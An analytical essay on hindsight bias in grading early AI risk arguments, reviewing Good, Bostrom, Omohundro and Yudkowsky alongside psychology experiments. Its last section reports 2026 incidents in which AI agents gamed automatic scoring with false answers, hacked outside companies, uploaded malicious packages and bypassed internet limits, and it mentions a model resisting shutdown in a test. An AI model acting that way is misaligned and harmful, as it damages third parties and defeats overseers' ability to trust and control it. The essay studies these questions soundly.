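# Hindsight bias in judging how credible early AI risk arguments were

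## What did the early arguments claim, and what is there to score?

In the decades before 2010, a small number of writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe for humanity. People who assess these early AI risk arguments today know how AI developed afterwards, and that knowledge can distort their judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. To judge how credible the arguments were at the time, we first need to establish what these writers claimed, and their claims varied more than later summaries suggest.

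Four texts contain most of the early argument. The statistician Good (1965) described how machines that design machines could surpass human intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) asked what goals such a machine might have. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal would lead a capable machine into the same troubling behaviour. The broadest of the four texts is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He remarked in the draft that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

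Their case comes down to five claims:

1. Machines can far exceed human intelligence.
2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it.
3. Most goals yield dangerous instrumental goals, meaning aims such as self-preservation and gaining resources, which are useful for almost any final goal.
4. Human values are hard to specify, or to instil in a machine.
5. The change may be too fast for people to correct a mistake.

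None of the four wrote the list in this form, and they did not hold every item with the same confidence.

### Beyond the human level, with any goal

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, so it doesn't support claim 1. It also doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and claim 5 depends on both.

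The arguments for claim 1 appear elsewhere. Bostrom pointed to growing computing power and the prospect of imitating the brain's own methods. He concluded cautiously that nobody had good grounds for assuming a negligible chance that superintelligence (an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field) would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. Yudkowsky added that nothing about the human level would make progress stop there.

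Good's paper was hardly a warning in the modern sense, since its first sentence says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In his best-known line, he called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations drop that proviso, though Gizmodo kept it. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. The worry is older still, as Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, according to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

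Bostrom illustrated claim 2 with paperclips. It seemed to him "perfectly possible" that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Yudkowsky gave a more general reason, which was that the human species is a tiny dot on a map of all possible minds. He suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He thought people expect AIs to be like humans because people evolved to predict other people. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects heard stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors over every square centimetre of the earth, and still pictured it in strongly human terms.

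This supports a modest version of claim 2, that designers cannot count on a capable system having good values. A stronger version, that most powerful AI systems will lack good values, depends on which designs developers pick from the map, and the size of the map is no evidence about that. Critics could accept the modest version without much trouble. Yudkowsky set out his case as separate statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that statement too full of jargon to judge.

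### Why a chess robot might resist its owner

Omohundro argued for claim 3 using an example he chose because it seemed harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version of the argument, he said that a chess robot would try to stop its owner from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless it was designed very carefully.

He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever kind of software it runs on. Those actions include improving its own software, because a better algorithm would help the system for the rest of its future. The system also has a reason to make its goal explicit and guard it, because an accidental change to the goal would last just as long.

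Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy. According to the theorem, an agent that avoids every loss of this sort must act as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro applied this to the chess robot. It can't play chess once it is off, so letting someone switch it off has very low utility. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal, so the robot will acquire them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

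The theorem supports less of this argument than it seems to. It concerns whether an agent's choices are consistent and doesn't specify what the agent values. A robot whose only goal was to win its current game by noon would gain nothing from surviving past noon. The argument for self-preservation needs a goal that extends far into the future, and the chess robot has one because Omohundro measured its success by all the games it might ever play. He also hedged the claim. In the abstract of his paper, he called the drives tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and the talk covered three odd cases in which a system would change its own utility function, for instance to deter an opponent by acquiring a desire for revenge that the opponent could see. Claim 3 therefore describes what happens by default, and a machine successfully designed to accept shutdown would not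 refute it.

### Getting the goal right the first time

Bostrom had used one of the same steps as a reassurance. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately discard it, just as a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence would also keep a bad goal, which is why claim 4 matters so much. Bostrom listed several ways to get the goal wrong: the builders might make the machine serve only themselves, a well-meaning team might make a big mistake, or the machine might bring about a false utopia that lacks something essential to human life. He was fairly unworried about the wording of requests, since people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they had meant. He saw more difficulty in giving it a top goal that would make it care about the answer.

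Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and making that recognition the source of their values. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful AI built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. Yudkowsky later quoted the substance of Hibbard's objection in *Magical Categories*. It was that anyone able to build a superintelligence will be able to build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no such recogniser would mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

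Hibbard had a fair point about accuracy, but his answer doesn't address what changes when the machine becomes more powerful. While a machine is weak, pleasing people may be its only way to produce smiles, so the training appears to work. A far more powerful machine has other ways, and nobody has tested the recogniser on them. The AI might also understand that its makers meant something else and still act on the goal they installed. Claim 4 can therefore mean either that machines will fail to understand human values or that they may understand those values without adopting them. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the second reading, and a grader who has only the first in mind will score the claim differently.

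### How fast is too fast

For claim 5, Bostrom suggested that the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". Yudkowsky reached for the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor each fission triggers, on average, some number *k* of further fissions. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself likewise triggers *k* further improvements. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

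1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below one. Yudkowsky compared 0.9994 with 1.0006. At 0.9994 the total is about 1,667 improvements, and the process dies out. At 1.0006 it never stops. Researchers who raise *k* slowly and steadily could thus cross the threshold with no change in their own pace to warn them.

The arithmetic shows how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, so slow AI research doesn't imply that AI itself will improve slowly. It does not show that the effect would be fast in calendar time. At a factor of 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round takes more than 1,100 rounds to double, so the speed depends on how long a round lasts. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because transistors work much faster than neurons, but that advantage shrinks if each round also has to wait for experiments or new chips. He admitted that he had no precise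 calculation or precisely confirmed theory, but he still considered sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than the alternative.

### The catastrophe is a conclusion

None of the five claims states that a catastrophe will happen, so a claim can prove true without settling whether one will. Predicting a catastrophe also requires assuming that somebody will build a machine with a far-reaching goal, that the goal will be a bad one, and that no safeguard will hold. Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from much the same premises. Bostrom thought superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology, and concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". Omohundro hoped that careful design would give these systems wisdom as well as intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the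 obvious path to disaster was a builder's mistaken belief that an AI would be friendly, which makes the disaster avoidable in principle.

Suppose a reader gives claim 1 a probability of 80 percent, and each later claim 80 percent assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, and the additional assumptions still have to hold. But the probability of catastrophe could be higher than 33 percent, because the conclusion could be true even if one of the claims is false. For example, people might have years to correct a mistake and still fail to do it.

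### Four separate grades

Asking whether the early writers "were right" combines several questions. One is whether a claim is true, and another is how strongly the argument supported it. A third is how reliable the author is, which depends on their whole record of judgements. The fourth is what credence a reader should have had at the time, meaning the probability they should have assigned to the claim.

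A forecast of Good's earns different grades for its truth, its argument, its author's reliability and the credence it deserved at the time. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records mistaken predictions about AI, quotes his statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The prediction was false. The argument for the date was thin, since the explosion reasoning contains no dates and Good himself wrote that designers first needed to understand more about the brain or about thought. The miss hardly counts against his reliability, because even a good forecaster will be wrong nearly half the time about things he calls slightly more probable than not. A reader in 1965 might sensibly have put the probability at 10 or 20 percent, well below Good's figure but high enough to take the subject seriously. One can dispute that estimate, but the fact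 that no such machine was built by the end of the century doesn't settle whether it was reasonable.

### Credence, base rate and likelihood ratio

Two more terms help in working out what a reader's credence should have been. A base rate is how often a given kind of claim has proved true or a given kind of event has happened. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

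Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 warnings about new technologies prove true. A reader who knows nothing else about a new warning might start from this base rate of 5 percent. An expert then looks for a serious flaw in the warning and finds none. Suppose experts find no serious flaw in 60 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. Then 30 of the 50 true warnings pass the check, and so do 190 of the 950 false ones. The reader's credence should rise to 30 out of 220, or about 14 percent. That is nearly triple the base rate, but the warning is still much more likely to be false than true.

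The choice of base rate matters a great deal, and it was unusually hard to make for AI. Yudkowsky noted that AI catastrophes, unlike asteroid strikes, have no actuarial statistics to consult. He took this as a reason for more worry, but a sceptic could take it as a reason to fall back on the record of failed predictions about technology in general. Neither could reasonably have started from a credence of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise it. Good, for example, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data, according to Gizmodo.

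## How does knowing the outcome change the judgement?

Readers of Omohundro or Yudkowsky in 2009 had to decide how much to believe them without knowing what AI would become. Anyone who grades those writers today has to reconstruct that judgement while knowing much of what came next. Psychologists have studied this kind of reconstruction since the 1970s, mostly with wars, lawsuits and medical cases, and have found that it is prone to hindsight bias and outcome bias. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision or belief as better or worse because of how things turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing about its quality.

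### A war in Nepal with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Fischhoff's original paper, describes the best-known experiment on hindsight, which dates from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders knew how to fight on plains, but in the mountains they struggled even to find the enemy.

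Fischhoff randomly divided 100 English-speaking students into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence giving the supposed result of the war, which was different for each group. Only one of these results, a British victory, was true. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been in light of the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate in the group that heard no result | Average estimate in the group that heard this result |
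|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimates in the middle column add up to about 100 percent, as they should, but those in the right-hand column add up to almost 171 percent. Every group judged from the same passage, which can't have favoured all four endings at once.

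Fischhoff repeated the test with Hebrew-speaking students and with new cases about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. Hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He also converted the shifts into likelihood ratios, which averaged 1.96, so hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. The ratio tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for anyone judging a forecast that most people found far-fetched when it appeared.

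The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". In the same way, a passing remark in a 2008 paper can seem like a clear signal once the reader knows which remarks to look for.

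### Trying to forget the ending

Fischhoff had not asked these students to ignore the result, so he gave the four cases to 80 other students, again with a supposed outcome for each, and told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". If they had succeeded, their answers would have matched those of the students who never heard a result. Instead, they gave the outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average shift was 9.2 points, nearly as large as without the instruction.

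The evidence that people cannot disregard a known outcome, even when told to, comes from the riot and therapy cases. In the therapy case, the estimated probability of one outcome for a patient called George rose from 39 to 57 percent. The Gurkha war in Nepal is a poor example because the estimates rose for two outcomes and fell for the other two, with an average shift of only about one point. Fischhoff attributed this weak result to sampling error. The large shifts reported for the Gurkha war come from a different experiment, so they are not evidence that the instruction fails.

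In a further experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had heard an outcome overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. This experiment comes closest to judging old arguments, because someone who asks in 2026 what Bostrom's critics ought to have seen in 2003 is attempting the same task.

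People may be able to partly set aside what they know about an outcome. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which the average estimate for the actual outcome fell from about 59 percent under hindsight instructions to 49 percent when the same participants later answered under foresight instructions. Part of the hindsight bias may therefore depend on how people interpret the question.

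Knowing the outcome can reverse a verdict. Yudkowsky himself wrote about hindsight bias in a 2007 blog post, *Hindsight bias*, which describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski based on a real lawsuit. A city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and a blockage at the bridge caused a flood. Participants had to find the city negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10 percent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought no precautions were necessary, but 57 percent of those who also knew about the flood found the city negligent. When participants who knew about the flood were explicitly warned to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent still found the city negligent.

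### Have other researchers found the same effect?

Later researchers have repeated the experiment with the instruction to ignore the ending, and their results conflict. They report the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

*d* = (average with the outcome − average without it) / standard deviation

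If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a *d* of 0.12 means a shift of 2.4 points and a *d* of 0.60 a shift of 12 points. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.12 means that about 55 percent of the people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. For a *d* of 0.60 it is about 73 percent, and with no effect it would be 50 percent.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 890 participants and found an average *d* of 0.60. But in Brazil, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 participants, and a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. They give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which has a midpoint of 0.22, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

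FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The additional failure is a work by Pinto (2024), but it may not be independent. The sentence FORRT quotes for Pinto's result differs by one word from a sentence in Seda and colleagues' abstract, and both works extend Fischhoff's experiment to symptoms of depression. They probably describe the same project, so it would be unwise to count them as two failures, although the atlas doesn't confirm that they share a sample.

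Chen and colleagues ran a second study, with 608 participants, based on a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff about the results of scientific research. It tested judgements about the future instead of the past, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives its average *d* as 0.40.

An effect of 0.60 should have been easy to detect with 431 people, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the Brazilian result. Differences in the materials or participants may explain it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, put the literature at more than 800 scholarly papers, though journals tend to favour positive results, which makes that number less reassuring. Even so, one failure, or possibly two, isn't enough to make the effect doubtful. It does make the effect's size uncertain, so nobody can correct a grade for an early AI argument by subtracting a fixed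 number of points.

### "I said it", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, which they call memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability.

Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier judgement. Suppose a computer scientist put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent in 2009, and now sincerely remembers having said 15. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth observed this error in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had, and for events that had not happened, they remembered giving lower ones.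 A long period without an AI catastrophe could thus lead people to remember being less worried than they were, while a dramatic incident could lead them to remember being more worried.

Inevitability is the belief about the world that, given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened. If an AI system resists a shutdown command during a test, an observer might conclude that any company training powerful systems was bound to get this result. That conclusion goes well beyond the fact that one company got it.

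Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome. A person who first reads about Omohundro's chess robot after hearing of such a test may feel sure that they would have recognised the danger in 2008. This can happen without a failure of memory, because they have no earlier estimate to misremember.

In Roese and Vohs's model, the levels build on one another. Memory is the base, and people who believe they could have foreseen an event usually also believe it was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for this structure as sparse. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* instead treats the three levels as independent, so they can occur alone or together. The practical consequence for a grader is much the same either way. Checking an old diary might correct the computer scientist's memory of 2 percent, but it would not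 change any conviction that the outcome was inevitable.

### How a good story makes it worse

People who learn an outcome look for an explanation, and Roese and Vohs report that the better the explanation they find, the stronger the hindsight bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias, provided people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

Fischhoff compared judging with hindsight to solving a maze backwards. The route looks simple from the exit because the solver never meets the wrong turnings that someone starting at the entrance would. The history of AI risk can look just as simple in hindsight. Omohundro argued that machines would resist being switched off, and after companies built far more capable machines, one resisted in a test. This account omits every forecast that failed, including Good's date for ultraintelligence. It also leaves out other possible causes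 of the resistance. A system trained on human writing might resist because it imitates characters who do, in which case Omohundro would have predicted the behaviour correctly but for the wrong reason.

Roese and Vohs take a general explanation of this mistake from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People looking ahead can appreciate that many causes might combine to produce many different outcomes, but when they look back, they fix on the outcome that occurred and trace it to a few causes or even one. They leave out chance, and the past seems easier to predict than it was.

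Imagining that things could have gone differently tends to reduce hindsight bias, but it can strengthen the bias when it also explains the outcome. For example, someone who thinks that an athlete would have won if only she had trained harder has also found a neat reason why she lost. The thought "If only the laboratories had listened to Yudkowsky" has the same form, so it could strengthen the bias too.

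Investigators traced the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to a rubber seal, and there had been warnings about the seals. Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 post that fixing the seals in time would have required attention to every warning that looked equally serious beforehand, which would have cost far more than one repair. Early warnings about AI likewise competed with warnings about other technologies, and a fair judgement has to consider how they compared at the time.

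Motives also affect hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel in control of a situation that ends badly tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, since this spares them blame. Bystanders are more inclined to say they knew it all along. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. If the pattern extends to AI, developers and outside critics will give opposite accounts of how foreseeable an accident was, and neither account will be good evidence.

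Being proved right can also inflate people's trust in their own judgement. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned that they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and that the video supported their answer. They also rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. A reader who took AI risk seriously in 2009 could easily misremember their reasons as stronger than they were.

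### When the bias gets into the histories

Most people who judge the early arguments weren't following them at the time. They rely on histories, encyclopaedia entries and retrospective essays, whose authors also knew what happened next. Psychologists had already found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, and *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) reports one field study and three experiments on its causes. This matters in practice because Wikipedia is widely read, and people who never formed their own view can pick up an author's hindsight from a slanted article.

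Written accounts aren't necessarily worse than memory, however. An earlier paper by Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) is titled *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*. But Wikipedia has many editors who can correct one another, while a retrospective essay on AI risk usually has one author and a thesis, so it probably won't do as well.

### The same operation, with two endings

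Fischhoff's students had to estimate the probabilities themselves, so the ending could influence their estimates. Outcome bias can appear even when everyone knows the odds. In one example, a 55-year-old man has had to give up work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

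Without surgery, the man can expect to live about 10 more years. With it, he has a 92 percent chance of living about 15 more, which gives an average of 13.8 years (0.92 × 15) if the other 8 percent of patients die at once. The operation looks like a reasonable choice even before counting the relief from pain, and the calculation is the same whether this patient lives or dies.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates cases of this kind, along with monetary gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 cases, including the same decision with different outcomes. Some remembered their earlier rating and repeated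 it, which would have hidden part of the effect.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that study with 692 people and showed each only one ending. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a *d* of 0.77. Ratings were much lower after a failure but still averaged above zero, so people still thought on average that operating had been the right decision.

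People who said that outcomes should not count when evaluating a decision still showed the bias, with a *d* of 0.64. But only 44 people were in this group, and the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the effect could be small or very large. Most participants said that the outcome should count, so the gap in their ratings may reflect a principle they would openly defend. Calling that gap a bias assumes that the principle is wrong. Aiyer and colleagues also note that every group was told the outcome, so their data can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

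A grader who avoids hindsight bias can still show outcome bias. One grader might correctly judge that a paper from 2008 justified only 10 percent credence in its conclusion, then call the reasoning brilliant because later events seem to fit it. Another might agree on the 10 percent but call the paper foolish because no catastrophe has happened.

### Outcomes as evidence

Many of Aiyer's participants would presumably object that it is sensible to use the information an outcome provides. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that the ending of the war in Nepal is new data, so it is rational to revise one's estimate, and biased only to revise it too far.

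Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that learning an outcome can justify changing an estimate. He imagined a judge who knows of four wars exactly like the one between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge hears of another Gurkha victory, he may properly raise his estimate of their chances in such wars above 50 percent, to three in five by simple counting. He might also learn from the news which facts matter, such as how badly the climate affected British troops.

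Learning how a historical event ended can be a good reason to revise an estimate of how likely that ending was, but nobody can calculate how large the revision should be for a single event. Fischhoff remarked that if someone puts the chance of a thermonuclear war during the 1960s at 7 percent, no one can prove them wrong. This weakens his original test, because the students may have treated the ending as a legitimate clue. It is much less of a problem for the tests in which he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, or to guess the answers of others who did not know it. The ending was irrelevant to those tasks, so the correct shift was zero.

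The objection is stronger when the grader knows less than the person being judged. Baron and Hershey's students had the same information as the physician, so the patient's death couldn't be evidence of how well the physician had reasoned. A reader of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's papers sees only part of the thinking behind them. A correct prediction could therefore be evidence of skill that the text doesn't show, though it is weaker evidence if many other people were also making bold predictions.

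Roese and Vohs answer the objection by separating two uses of later knowledge. In a malpractice case they describe, a physician saw nothing wrong in an X-ray, and a later X-ray showed an unmistakable tumour. The later image should guide the patient's treatment now, but it is unreasonable to expect the first physician to have known what only that image could show. The law in many countries likewise judges defendants on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

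This answer allows us to trust a forecaster more now if their predictions keep coming true, but not to revise the credence their argument deserved when it appeared. A government deciding in 2026 how to regulate AI should use everything that has happened since 2009. Someone reading *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008 had none of this evidence, so it can't make their doubts any less reasonable.

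## Have the early warnings come true?

The catastrophe the early writers warned about had not happened by December 2026. No AI system had taken power from humanity or killed people on a large scale. That year, however, AI companies began to report behaviour much like what Omohundro and Yudkowsky had described in thought experiments, and some journalists concluded that the warnings were coming true.

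### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and handed out assignments. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

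Many of the agents treated their test problems as impossible and looked for ways to make the automatic scoring system accept false answers. Their attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and doing so wasn't their original aim.

The incident fits the pattern Omohundro described in claim 3, because access to another company's computers was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with that company. It also fits the second reading of claim 4, since the agents pursued a high score when OpenAI wanted an honest test. The comparison with the chess robot is weaker in one respect, because the robot would protect itself, whereas some of OpenAI's agents accepted failure in their own tests and wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". A defender of Omohundro could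 reply that an agent has little reason to protect itself when others that share its goal can achieve it without its help. That may well be right, but an argument that fits both behaviours gets less support from either.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. OpenAI's report supports the main facts, so the doubt is mostly about why the agents acted as they did.

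Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot, possibly the last one people would get, and that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% figure is an impression of distance, not a probability. Nobody knows how hard the remaining part would be, and it might require abilities these agents were far from having.

Other laboratories soon disclosed similar incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies and Meta's hacked one. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki and confirmed that they had reached RubyGems, a widely used code repository. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

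The companies slowed some of their work in response. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of Anthropic's riskier training. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). In each case people noticed a problem and had time to respond. Claim 5 is that people may not have time once AI is much more powerful, so these pauses are only slight evidence against it.

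### Two years of progress in one

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that this has begun. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks before publishing it in November.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of test scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range for the speed-up in the company's work on well-defined tasks was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

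METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, but considered that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's additional help produces about 40 percent of current progress (0.8 out of 2). People still lead the work and mostly use the models as assistants.

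In Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to trigger more than one further improvement. A doubled pace doesn't show that this is happening, because the pace could double once and then stay there. METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more without human help, and it found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, since its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

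There are also good reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The public can't properly examine the case either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

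The redactions matter because the publicly available models show less dramatic progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress. The trend looks different when METR adds models that Anthropic has not released. Research OpenAI published later in November found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Further measurements may not resolve the disagreement soon. Writing for METR that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

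So far, the evidence supports Good's general idea that AI can help to build better AI, but not Bostrom's suggestion that the last stretch might take days. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from automated research were low for its models as of July, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

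### A verdict that changed with the news

Critics often call people who expect AI to end in disaster "doomers". In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His best argument was that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*), whereas in the feared scenario one AI would rapidly improve itself and leave every rival behind. Sacks added that models still needed people to give them goals and check their work.

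This was evidence against one version of claim 5, in which a single machine races ahead of everyone. It didn't weaken claims 2 to 4, because several competing systems can all have bad goals. Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do, was "now effectively proven wrong". His claim seemed more plausible because OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many users.

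The MIT Technology Review asked 20 people who work on AI safety and governance whether they had changed their minds. The article's author republished its opening in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of those interviewed now expected dangerous AI to take slightly longer, but they were still worried. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said their case "isn't about imminence". That is a fair defence of the early texts, since the five claims contain no date, but it works less well for people who had told politicians that AGI was only a couple of years away.

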